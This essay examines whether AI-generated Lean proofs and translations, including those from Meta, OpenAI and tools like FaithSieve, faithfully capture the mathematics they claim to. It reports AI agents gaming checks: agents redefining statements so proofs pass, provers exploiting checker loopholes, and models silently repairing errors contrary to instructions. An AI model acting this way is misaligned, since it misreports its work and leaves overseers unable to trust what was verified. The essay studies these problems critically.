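AI systems can now translate whole books into Lean, which is far more text than anyone can easily check. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Meta in which about 30,000 AI agents translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, into 130,000 lines of Lean in one week.

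Two months later, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presented a much larger library called ATLAS. According to a third-party summary, SourcePulse's *atlas-lean by facebookresearch*, ATLAS covers 26 textbooks and contains 46,203 declarations, Lean's term for items such as definitions and theorems. The summary also reports that 92.7% of the declarations have proofs and that the system formalised 71.3% of the textbook statements it attempted.

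*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes three members of the Lean community who looked at the files and objected. Meta's paper claimed that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy wrote that he "could not find a single one which did not contain a fatal error" and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book and concluded that the system had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful of this kind.

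McCarthy's complaint is about statement fidelity. If he is right, the Lean theorems for that book may be valid, but they don't state what the book's theorems state. Nugent's complaint is mainly about the report. A correct theorem that was already in Mathlib is weak evidence that an AI system can formalise a textbook on its own.

Bastounis and colleagues quote no reply from Meta. A few comments on individual books also can't establish an error rate for all 26. Specialists would have to check a random sample of statements from each book to estimate one. But the objections are specific enough to make the 71.3% figure doubtful, especially since Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. The 92.7% figure doesn't reduce that doubt, because it measures how many declarations have proofs, and `evt_swapped` would count towards it.

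### Axiom audits and independent checkers

Step 4 is only as reliable as the software that runs it. Besides the kernel bug of July 2026, faults in the software around the kernel have occasionally let unproved results be accepted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three examples among the published proofs of one AI prover, caused by a fault that Lean's developers have since fixed. They expect any prover trained to maximise acceptances to find and use such loopholes, whether or not anyone intended it to.

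An axiom audit catches many of these cases by checking Lean's list of the axioms a theorem depends on. If a step is unfinished, Lean fills it with a special axiom, which appears in the list for every theorem that relies on that step. The list would also include any axiom that a careless or dishonest author could add to assert the desired result. The auditor rejects any theorem whose list includes anything beyond the three standard axioms. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran this audit on every proof that compiled in their experiments. For one prover, they discarded several proofs that had also passed the usual text search for `sorry`.

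Independent checkers, like those that accepted the Riemann proof, protect against faults in Lean's kernel. The Lean community also provides a tool called comparator, which checks that a submitted proof establishes the statement in a separate file and uses only permitted axioms. This stops a prover from quietly altering the statement.

With these precautions, step 4 is about as reliable as anything in mathematics. They don't make step 2 more reliable, because a proof of `evt_swapped` would pass all of them.

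### Why a proof can't certify the translation

CLEVER, a benchmark for AI systems that write verified programs, is an attempt to check the translation formally as well. Each of its 161 entries has an English description of a program and a human-written reference specification in Lean. The AI system must write its own Lean specification from the English description, then prove that it is equivalent to the reference.

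Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on all of CLEVER, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent couldn't prove its own specification equivalent to the reference, it had to report whether its specification was wrong, the reference was wrong, or the English allowed two reasonable readings. The researchers inspected the output of the strongest agent, Claude, combined its results into one verdict per entry, and sent their findings to CLEVER's creators.

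An audit of the CLEVER benchmark classed the reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries as arguably erroneous. In 13 more, the English had another valid reading, and 4 entries were impossible to complete because of faults in other fixed parts of the benchmark. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. This is good evidence that the faults are real, since the developers had reason to defend their own work, but it doesn't show that the remaining references are correct. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 entries, so a search may find few faults because it is weak.

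The errors made the benchmark's scores hard to interpret. In the first run, Claude wrote valid specifications for 147 entries by the agents' own judgement, but it could prove only 59 of them equivalent to the reference. With more guidance on writing specifications, the number judged valid rose to 157, but the number proved equivalent fell to 56. The test partly measured whether Claude guessed the same reading, or made the same mistake, as the person who wrote the reference.

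CLEVER's difficulty is an instance of a general problem, which Kallel and El Louadi call the grounding regress. Suppose Q is a question in ordinary language and S is its Lean translation. To prove that S matches Q, a formal verifier needs both in formal language, so someone has to write a formal version of Q, S′. The verifier can then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but this helps only if S′ matches Q. Adding a third version, S″, would raise the same problem. At some point, someone has to read a formal statement and judge whether it means the same as the question.

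Kallel and El Louadi trace the idea to a debate about program verification. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. Nobody does this with proofs about programs, which are long and tedious, so the three concluded that such proofs couldn't earn the same trust. In 1988 James Fetzer objected more precisely that a proof relates formal objects to each other, so it can't establish that a formal object corresponds to something outside the formal system, such as a physical computer. A proof about a program assumes that the machine behaves as the formal model does, and only observation can show whether it does. By the same argument, a Lean proof can't establish that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by their question.

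The regress argument seems right about proofs, but it doesn't support Kallel and El Louadi's further conclusion that no tool can make the final judgement. A person can compare S with Q without first writing a formal version of Q, and so can a language model, though either may be wrong. So far, models haven't done this well enough in experiments to be relied on. In Mohammad and Sheikh's tests, a language model that judged translations directly caught 63% of those that the researchers had deliberately altered and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones.

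Mechanical checks can also expose a bad translation, though they can't confirm that a translation is faithful. If a textbook theorem is true and a program finds a counterexample to the Lean version, the theorem was mistranslated.

Mohammad and Sheikh try to get more out of mechanical checks. Their method generates facts that should imply the original theorem or follow from it, translates these into Lean, and tests whether the candidate translation has the same logical relations to them. They report that it caught 90% of the altered statements at the same 3% rate of false alarms. But their definition of fidelity is seriously flawed, because it counts a translation as faithful if it can be proved equivalent to a correct one using Lean's library. Any two proved theorems are equivalent in this sense, since each follows from the library alone. By this definition, `evt_swapped` is a faithful translation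 of the extreme value theorem. In practice, Lean's automation gets only 30 seconds per test and often fails to find such proofs. These failures may be what allows the method to distinguish good translations from true but irrelevant ones. If so, a stronger automatic prover could make the method worse at telling them apart.

Bastounis and colleagues give a different argument that fidelity is unattainable. Suppose a book defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, and then makes some trivial claim about 1/(n + 1). If the equation has a solution for every natural number, n doesn't exist and the claim is meaningless. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation compiles anyway. For some families of equations, no algorithm can decide in every case whether n exists, so none can always decide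 whether a faithful translation is possible. The mathematics is sound, but its practical importance is limited. A translator could state the existence of n as an explicit assumption. Human experts can't decide every case either, and mathematicians rarely define things whose existence nobody has established.

### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Someone has to judge the statement, so a practical approach is to make that job as small as possible. For `evt_faithful`, the auditor reads three lines and looks up the Mathlib definitions of `IsCompact`, `Nonempty` and `ContinuousOn`, which many people have used.

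The auditor can skip the proof, including its intermediate lemmas. If a lemma is badly translated, the kernel still lets later steps use only what the lemma actually establishes. Either that is enough to prove the main theorem or the proof fails. But the auditor can't skip the definitions that the main theorem uses, directly or through other definitions, because a mistake in one changes what the theorem means.

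Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to research mathematics in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. MIP\* = RE, a theorem in quantum complexity theory, shows roughly that two very powerful provers who share quantum entanglement can convince a referee with limited computing power that a given program eventually halts. The proof depends on a test in which the referee asks the provers for values of a polynomial. Provers who pass with high probability must give answers close to those of provers who actually evaluate a polynomial. An earlier analysis of a similar test had a gap that affected the original proof of MIP\* = RE, so researchers had good reason to check the replacement.

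AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days, under human supervision. They also changed statements when proofs got difficult, which Lu and colleagues call statement drift. In one case, the paper claimed that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix expression. An agent defined the sum to be that expression, so the equation became true by definition and proved nothing. Another lemma was supposed to construct an object, but the Lean version assumed the object existed. The kernel accepted both. At the end of April, only the main theorem still contained a `sorry` placeholder, which made the project look almost finished, but 114 of its 283 target declarations were incomplete or unsettled. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten before falling to zero.

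At the end, a co-author of the original mathematical paper audited the top-level statements and, with the team, reviewed every definition those statements depended on, down to Lean's primitives. An axiom audit found only the standard axioms. The human readers also had to settle disagreements between the Lean version and the published paper, and sometimes the paper was wrong. For instance, the published theorem lacked a condition that a certain number be greater than zero, so the team added it. Thomas Vidick later completed a formal proof of all of MIP* = RE on top of this library.

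How much work a reader saves by checking only the statements depends on the definitions they use. In OpenAI's August release of ten results, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, so the statements made up about 0.3% of the total. But the statement files introduced 218 definitions of their own, even for concepts that Mathlib already defines, and a reader had to compare each one with its standard meaning. According to the project's own records, AI agents had done the review.

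One of the ten results was a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra built from a group determines the group. The Lean statement is 223 lines long. Within a day, an anonymous-looking critique claimed that the groups in the counterexample fail one of the conjecture's conditions. Others disputed this, and the matter was still unresolved four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi take this as evidence that formal proof has made expert judgement the scarce resource, but the example is less clear than they suggest. By their own account, the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way, so if the kernel is sound, the groups in the Lean proof satisfy it. Doubts about other definitions are more reasonable. For example, the release defines one key property using only spaces in a particular size class, and a specialist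 would have to judge whether that matters. This question is narrower than whether the whole proof is right, but few people know both the field and Lean well enough to answer it.

An audit of this kind also has to be kept up to date. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), on the formalisation of a probability textbook, treats a review as out of date if the source text, the Lean statement or a relevant definition has changed since.

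Even a current and careful audit covers only what the theorem means. It does not establish whether the Lean proof follows the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues dispute that it does in the case of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

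## Does a verified formal proof vouch for the written argument?

AI companies often publish a new mathematical result both as a paper in ordinary mathematical English and as a Lean proof. Lean checks only the formal proof, and the paper may argue differently. A formal proof has argument fidelity if it follows the same reasoning as the written proof it supposedly verifies. It can lack argument fidelity even when the Lean statement means exactly what the paper's theorem means.

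### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Bastounis and colleagues show this with a school-level example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and it is true. Taking out the common factor x − 1 gives

p(x) = x²(x − 1) − (x − 1) = (x² − 1)(x − 1) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1, so the product isn't negative either.

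The researchers then wrote a deliberately wrong proof. It puts the double root in the wrong place, factoring p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and concludes that p(x) ≥ 0 because both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The conclusion wouldn't follow even from this factorisation, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

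They gave this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, and asked for the same argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that compiled, but with the correct factorisation. A proof of this kind can look like this:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
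  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line that starts with `have` contains the factorisation, and `ring` is a tactic that proves algebraic identities. A faithful translation would put `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2` in that line, and `ring` would fail. No faithful translation of the wrong proof can compile, so ChatGPT could satisfy only half of the request. Fixing the mistake helps if the user finds out about it. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the file would conclude that the original proof was right.

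Their other small example starts from a correct written proof that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for any real symmetric matrix A, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The written proof changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal, which turns tr(A²) into a sum of squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates, because tr(A²) is already the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For a 2×2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, tr(A²) is a² + 2b² + c². Few mathematicians would mind the shortcut, but the Lean proof contains nothing about diagonalisation, so it would have compiled even if the written proof had got that step wrong.

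### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found that they do not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, a fluid that starts out smooth and at rest can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the solution breaks down. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* (2026) reports that the company's agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours and spent another 17 on the Lean version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, called the problem "apparently" solved.

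OpenAI describes its Lean files as formalisations of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the files with the paper and found places where they differ.

One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions of two variables that repeat in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The operator N takes such a function to its rate of change along the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). If F has average zero, N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is F. N⁻¹F can be rougher than F, and the lemma limits how much. In the paper, a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 gives a bound on the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m. The closest Lean theorem needs a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

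The extra derivative comes from the way each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and waves with larger |k| have finer ripples. Up to constants, the paper's argument runs as follows:

1. Reversing N divides the coefficient of each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number can be close to zero, but never much closer than 1/|k|, so the division enlarges the coefficient by a factor of at most about |k|.
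2. Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies it by up to another |k|ᵐ.
3. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its own coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
4. Each wave therefore contributes at most about 1/|k|³. The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from zero is proportional to r, so the total is roughly the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite.

The Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴. That series also converges, but the faster decay requires one more derivative of F, so the Lean theorem assumes more than the paper's estimate and is weaker. The paper's version looks right, since the bound in the first step is a standard fact about √2. But a mathematician who used the four-derivative estimate because OpenAI's proof was "verified in Lean" would be relying on a result that the matching Lean theorem doesn't establish.

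The difference is larger in the pressure-flux bound. Near its end, the paper proves that two solutions of a fluid problem must have the same velocity by showing that the difference w between their velocities is zero. One step in that proof bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R. The paper's bound depends only on the size of w in that region, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply w varies there. Neither bound is easy to derive from the other.

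Both proofs must bound the Riesz transforms, operations that relate the pressure to the velocity. The paper cites a theorem for functions whose size is measured by integrating their absolute value to the power 3/2. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses derivatives so that it can integrate the square instead, where the corresponding fact follows easily from Fourier analysis. Those derivatives produce the additional term in its bound. The Lean route was probably easier to formalise because it avoids the cited theorem. Its bound is also stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

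Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

That reply supports the theorem, but it implies that the formal proof need not follow the written argument. If the two are different proofs, the kernel has checked only the formal one, and anyone who wants to know whether the written one is right has to read it.

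It is unclear how often the written and formal proofs diverge. The researchers used ChatGPT to search for mismatches, and began their prompts by telling it they were concerned about a mistranslation. This encourages ChatGPT to report problems, so the search can't give an error rate. The two mismatches they published are better supported, because the researchers quote the Lean code and anyone can compare it with the paper. They also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, based on a preliminary look.

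They also go too far when they write that a correct formal proof gives readers no information about the written one. A false theorem would guarantee a mistake in the written proof, and the formal proof rules that out by showing that the theorem is true. The more similar the two arguments are, the more the formal proof supports the written one. In Lemma 8.6 they differ by a single derivative, so the formal proof is good evidence that the paper's general approach works there, although it doesn't certify the paper's exact claims.

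### Why "revise until Lean accepts" doesn't keep the argument

These mismatches are to be expected, given how formal proofs are usually produced. A model gets a Lean statement and a written proof. It writes a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the Lean proof proves the Lean statement, so the model gains nothing by staying close to the written proof.

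If step 7 of a written proof is false, Lean will reject every faithful version of it, so the model can succeed only by replacing the step. If step 7 is true but depends on a theorem that nobody has formalised, the model can formalise that theorem or find a proof that avoids it, and Lean will accept either. A successful formal proof must therefore replace the steps where the paper is wrong, which are the ones the auditor would most like to know about.

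The agents in the MIP\* = RE project changed statements when proofs became difficult, and the human reviewers noticed because they compared the statements with the paper. A change to the argument is easier to miss, because someone checking only the theorem can skip that part of the file.

One remedy is to translate the Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check both that the English describes the Lean proof and that it matches the original paper's reasoning. Both checks are needed to vindicate the original paper. But if the aim is a correct proof that people can read, the translation can replace the original text, and only the first check is needed. The written account of Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 728 came about in roughly this way.

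Another option is to link every numbered lemma in the paper to a Lean theorem and have readers compare the statements one by one. They would immediately see the mismatch between four and five derivatives. The paper's proof of each lemma could still differ from the Lean proof, but a wrong lemma would no longer go unnoticed just because the final theorem is correct. This would take a lot of work, because readers would have to compare hundreds of statements when the truth of the theorem depends on only a few.

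### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why no software could solve the translation problem completely. They prove that one task a translator may face is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

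Their theorem concerns definitions like the one in the previous section, where n is the smallest number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. Such a definition makes sense only if some number has that property. A device that solved the halting problem could determine whether the equation has a solution for any single n, because a simple program can try all possible values and stop when it finds one. So one could test 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first n with no solution. But if the equation has a solution for every n, this search goes on forever. The device can't determine that in advance, because it works only for ordinary programs and the search uses the device itself.

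The researchers prove that no cleverer method exists by using a theorem completed in 1970. It turns any program into a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. The equation therefore lacks a solution for some n exactly when the program runs forever on some input, and logicians already knew that even a device that solves the halting problem cannot decide this in general. Definitions with longer alternations of "for every" and "there exists" make the task arbitrarily hard. In this sense the researchers call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

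This worst-case result applies to a translator that must always answer and never be wrong. A translator that may answer "I can't tell" avoids this limit, and the researchers conclude that a trustworthy translator would sometimes have to give that answer. Theorem proving has a similar limit, because no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs, yet AlphaProof and its successors prove many. The hard cases are also rare in ordinary texts.

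More importantly, the theorem is about whether definitions make sense, not whether a Lean proof follows a paper's reasoning, and it is unrelated to either of the Navier–Stokes mismatches. ChatGPT took 3 minutes and 24 seconds to find the extra derivative in Lemma 8.6. The practical obstacle seems to be that the usual procedure has no step for finding such differences.

The theorem rules out a translator that people could trust on every text as they trust the kernel on every proof. Tools for checking fidelity will therefore make mistakes or leave some cases undecided, and someone will have to measure how often.

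### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company also gave the number of problems tried, which it had left out of its August release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports roughly 4,000, so if each group answers one problem, the model produced a claimed result for about one problem in eleven.

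Many of the manuscripts had no formal proof, but sources differ on how many. Melissa Lee of Monash University, writing in Information Age (2026) in the week of the release, reports 300 formalised main results. Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, puts the share at about 42%. These may be the same count, since 300 is about 42% of the 722 manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported on 9 October that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification. The numbers may also have changed as OpenAI added formal proofs.

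*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected statements. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

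Formalising the three results would probably have exposed the sign error, though revising the proof until Lean accepted it could also have fixed the error in the Lean version and left it in the text. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have given readers good reason to believe the theorems, but they would still have had to check whether the manuscripts' written arguments prove them.

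Few people seem able to do that quickly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But the quality varies. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better than before, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

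### The Yang–Mills proof

The Yang–Mills result was a clearer case of experts accepting a theorem without understanding the argument. According to OpenAI, quoted by Peter Woit of Columbia University in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models had a written proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October, ten days before the announcement.

On 10 November, the committee of five physicists that had been keeping the proof private said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that the committee had checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. The members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They published the Lean files but withheld the written proof.

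Checking the Lean statement was a sensible way to decide whether the theorem was true. But the check couldn't show whether the written proof was correct, and the committee had said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. About a month after the announcement, following criticism of the secrecy, the committee published the manuscript too. Woit notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that its assessments mainly compare the Lean formalisation with the claims in the text. That comparison doesn't show whether the arguments match.

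In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit also argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. He quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes that form unless further properties come with it. The committee judged that the proof settles the existence half of the problem. One of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Edward Witten, who calls the proof a "very important milestone". Having the written argument wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about the theorem's statement.

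### What readers lose without the argument

Tymoczko's argument about the four colour theorem started from the idea that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and be convinced by it. Appel and Haken's proof failed this test because only a computer had checked some of its cases. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is a proof, not what makes it one. On his view, a computer gives people another way to find out.

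A formal proof of the four colour theorem, which Lee dates to 2008, left little reason to doubt the result. If only reliability mattered, Teller's reply would settle the question, for OpenAI's proofs as well. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, suggested in 1994 that mathematicians already believed the theorem and were unhappy mainly because they wanted to understand why it was true.

The reaction to the Navier–Stokes proof supports Thurston. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had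 hoped that deeper insight into the equations would bring new tools for understanding complicated flows, and perhaps better models of turbulence, but knowing only that a singularity can form doesn't provide those tools.

Readers of the four colour proof were better off in one way, because Appel and Haken's explanation of their strategy also described what the computer had done. The part nobody could survey was a long list of similar cases. Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper are trying to learn the strategy from a text that may describe a different proof from the one Lean checked. Even if they come to understand the written argument, they can't conclude from Lean's check that it is correct.

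The loss needn't be permanent. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes paper could help his field after serious rewriting. A Lean file is also a complete argument, and anyone can examine any step, although nobody will read a million lines from start to finish. According to Woit, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations from the Yang–Mills code within hours of its release. These explanations at least start from the proof that the kernel accepted, but they are prose, so someone still has to check that they describe it correctly.

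## How far can formal checking reach into reasoning in ordinary language?

Lean checked the Navier–Stokes theorem but not OpenAI's written argument, because the formal proof could take a different route. An auditor can try to check the written argument directly through partial formalisation. This means splitting the argument into steps, listing the premises each step needs, translating whatever a formal language can express, and having a program check whether each step follows. It doesn't require formalising the whole subject first, so researchers have tried it on tax law, biomedicine and software as well as mathematics.

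### A benefits claim, step by step

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for a model's chain of thought. In its example, a document says that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Asked whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, a model answers yes in four steps.

A language model translates each step into a logical formula. A conventional program called an SMT solver, which works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then compares the step with what the argument has already established. If the step couldn't be false while the earlier formulas are true, it follows from them. If it couldn't be true alongside them, it contradicts them. If neither holds, the language model looks for a further premise in the question, the document or common sense,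 and the solver tries again. Charlie's case goes like this:

1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." The question states this, so the system adds it as a premise.
2. "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023." This doesn't follow yet. The system adds a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.
3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." The system adds the document's rule about children under 21, and the narrower claim follows from it.
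4. "Charlie qualifies in 2023." This follows from the first three steps without any new premise.

The solver has now established that Charlie qualifies if the premises are true. Someone still has to check a birth certificate to confirm that Charlie was born in 2005, and check the law to confirm that the document contains the current rule.

The solver also can't check how the translator read the case. Suppose, to add an invented detail, that Charlie lives in a university hall during term and goes home to Bob for the holidays. The translator might still write `LivesWith(charlie, bob)`. The solver treats this as a symbol that is either true or false, and the argument passes. If the translator decides that Charlie doesn't live with Bob, the same argument fails. The correct translation depends on what "live with" means in this regulation, and the solver has no information about that.

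Even a small example like this is easy to get wrong. Feng and colleagues write that their system would report a contradiction if the model had said Charlie is at most 15, but the premises above set only an upper limit of 18 on Charlie's age, so Charlie could still be 15 or younger. The solver would find the claim unsupported, and the language model would start searching for a premise to support it. A contradiction would require the added premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17.

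### How many arguments pass

Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. A chain of thought passes only if the system can find consistent premises from which every step follows.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers overall | Correct answers among chains that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles with stated rules) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
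| BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

Passing the formal check is good evidence of a correct answer in the logic puzzles, where the question supplies the facts and rules. In biomedicine, it raises the chance of a correct answer by only about three percentage points. These figures measure whether the conclusion is correct, so they don't show whether the argument for it is sound.

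Almost every pass depends on premises that a language model supplied. When the system ran without these premises, at most 3.3% of the chains passed on any of the three question sets, and only 0.6% passed in tax law. The system therefore has a second language model judge the premises. This model found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the question set. Since one unacceptable premise can lead to a false conclusion, a reader still has to check the list of premises, though it is short and explicit, unlike the original chain of thought.

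### Translators that correct the mistake

Disputed premises are rarer in mathematics, so translation errors are easier to study there. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks students' proofs in a university linear algebra course. The student types or photographs a proof. Language models split it into small claims, write each one as a Lean statement, and then try to prove it. The tool translates the Lean statements back into English so that students who don't know Lean can see what it checked.

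Experts compared each step of 137 proofs from 23 study sessions with its Lean translation. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%).

The most common reason was that the translator fixed the student's mistake. A student might forget to transpose a matrix, so that the dimensions in a product no longer match. Lean won't compile such a product, and the translator keeps revising until its statement compiles, so it puts the transpose back. It did this even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's errors. OpenAI's proofs raised the same worry about revising until Lean accepts the result, but here the repair happens before anyone tries to prove the statement.

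LeanSide also rejected 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully. Small error rates per step add up over a proof. The tool marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, which together are more than a quarter. The error rate might well be higher elsewhere, because the prover relied on a library of lemmas prepared for the course's 14 questions and had trouble with students' unusual approaches.

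One false step passed even though its translation was faithful. The tool had classed the step as a restatement of a known fact, and the tool doesn't verify restatements. It also gives every assumption a green mark, since a student may assume anything. That is reasonable for homework, but in a medical argument people may disagree about the assumptions themselves.

Students were fairly good at spotting bad translations, agreeing with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. However, they were checking translations of their own reasoning, so they knew what they had meant. Someone auditing an AI system's argument has to work out the intended meaning of an ambiguous sentence from the text alone.

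### When a Lean result counts as evidence

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean more narrowly, to help find the first wrong step in a written mathematical proof. It accepts a Lean result as evidence only if the result concerns the written step being checked and means the same thing.

The first condition matters because a strong prover can skip over a mistake. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c may never mention b, so it doesn't show that either step is right. FaithSieve therefore has a language model break the proof into small changes, averaging about 16 per proof. The model marks suspicious changes, and only those and a few steps before them can go to Lean.

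For the second condition, a language model scores how well the Lean statement preserves the premises (P) and the conclusion (C), and gives it an overall score (H) for things like the direction of an implication. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the faithfulness score is √(P × C) × H. If the premises score 1 but the conclusion scores 0.25, the statement can get at most 0.5. Some faults, such as proving the converse, disqualify a statement whatever its score. If the statement passes, the system tries to prove or refute it in Lean. If it can't do either within ten minutes, it records the result as inconclusive and doesn't count it against the written proof.

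On 350 olympiad-style problems, GPT-5.4 alone identified the first wrong step or correctly said there was none 72.3% of the time. With FaithSieve, its accuracy was 81.4%. On 200 university-level problems, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5% with FaithSieve.

The experiments that removed parts of FaithSieve are more informative. With the small steps but no Lean or arithmetic checks, GPT-5.4 scored 73.4% on the olympiad problems. With formal checks but a looser faithfulness filter, it scored 70.9%, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 working alone. Loosely filtered formal evidence seems not to have helped, and may have hurt. The full system used about 137 times as many tokens as a single direct judgement, but the extra computing probably doesn't explain its advantage. In a separate test with a smaller model, the researchers used roughly as many tokens as FaithSieve to judge each proof 241 times, and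 accuracy stayed at 51%, compared with 61% for FaithSieve.

The filter looks weak, though. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and judged 20 unfaithful, and the filter had accepted 13 of those 20. Six of the 13 were vacuous or trivial. A weak filter is hard to reconcile with the large drop in accuracy when the researchers loosened it, and 20 statements are too few to resolve the conflict.

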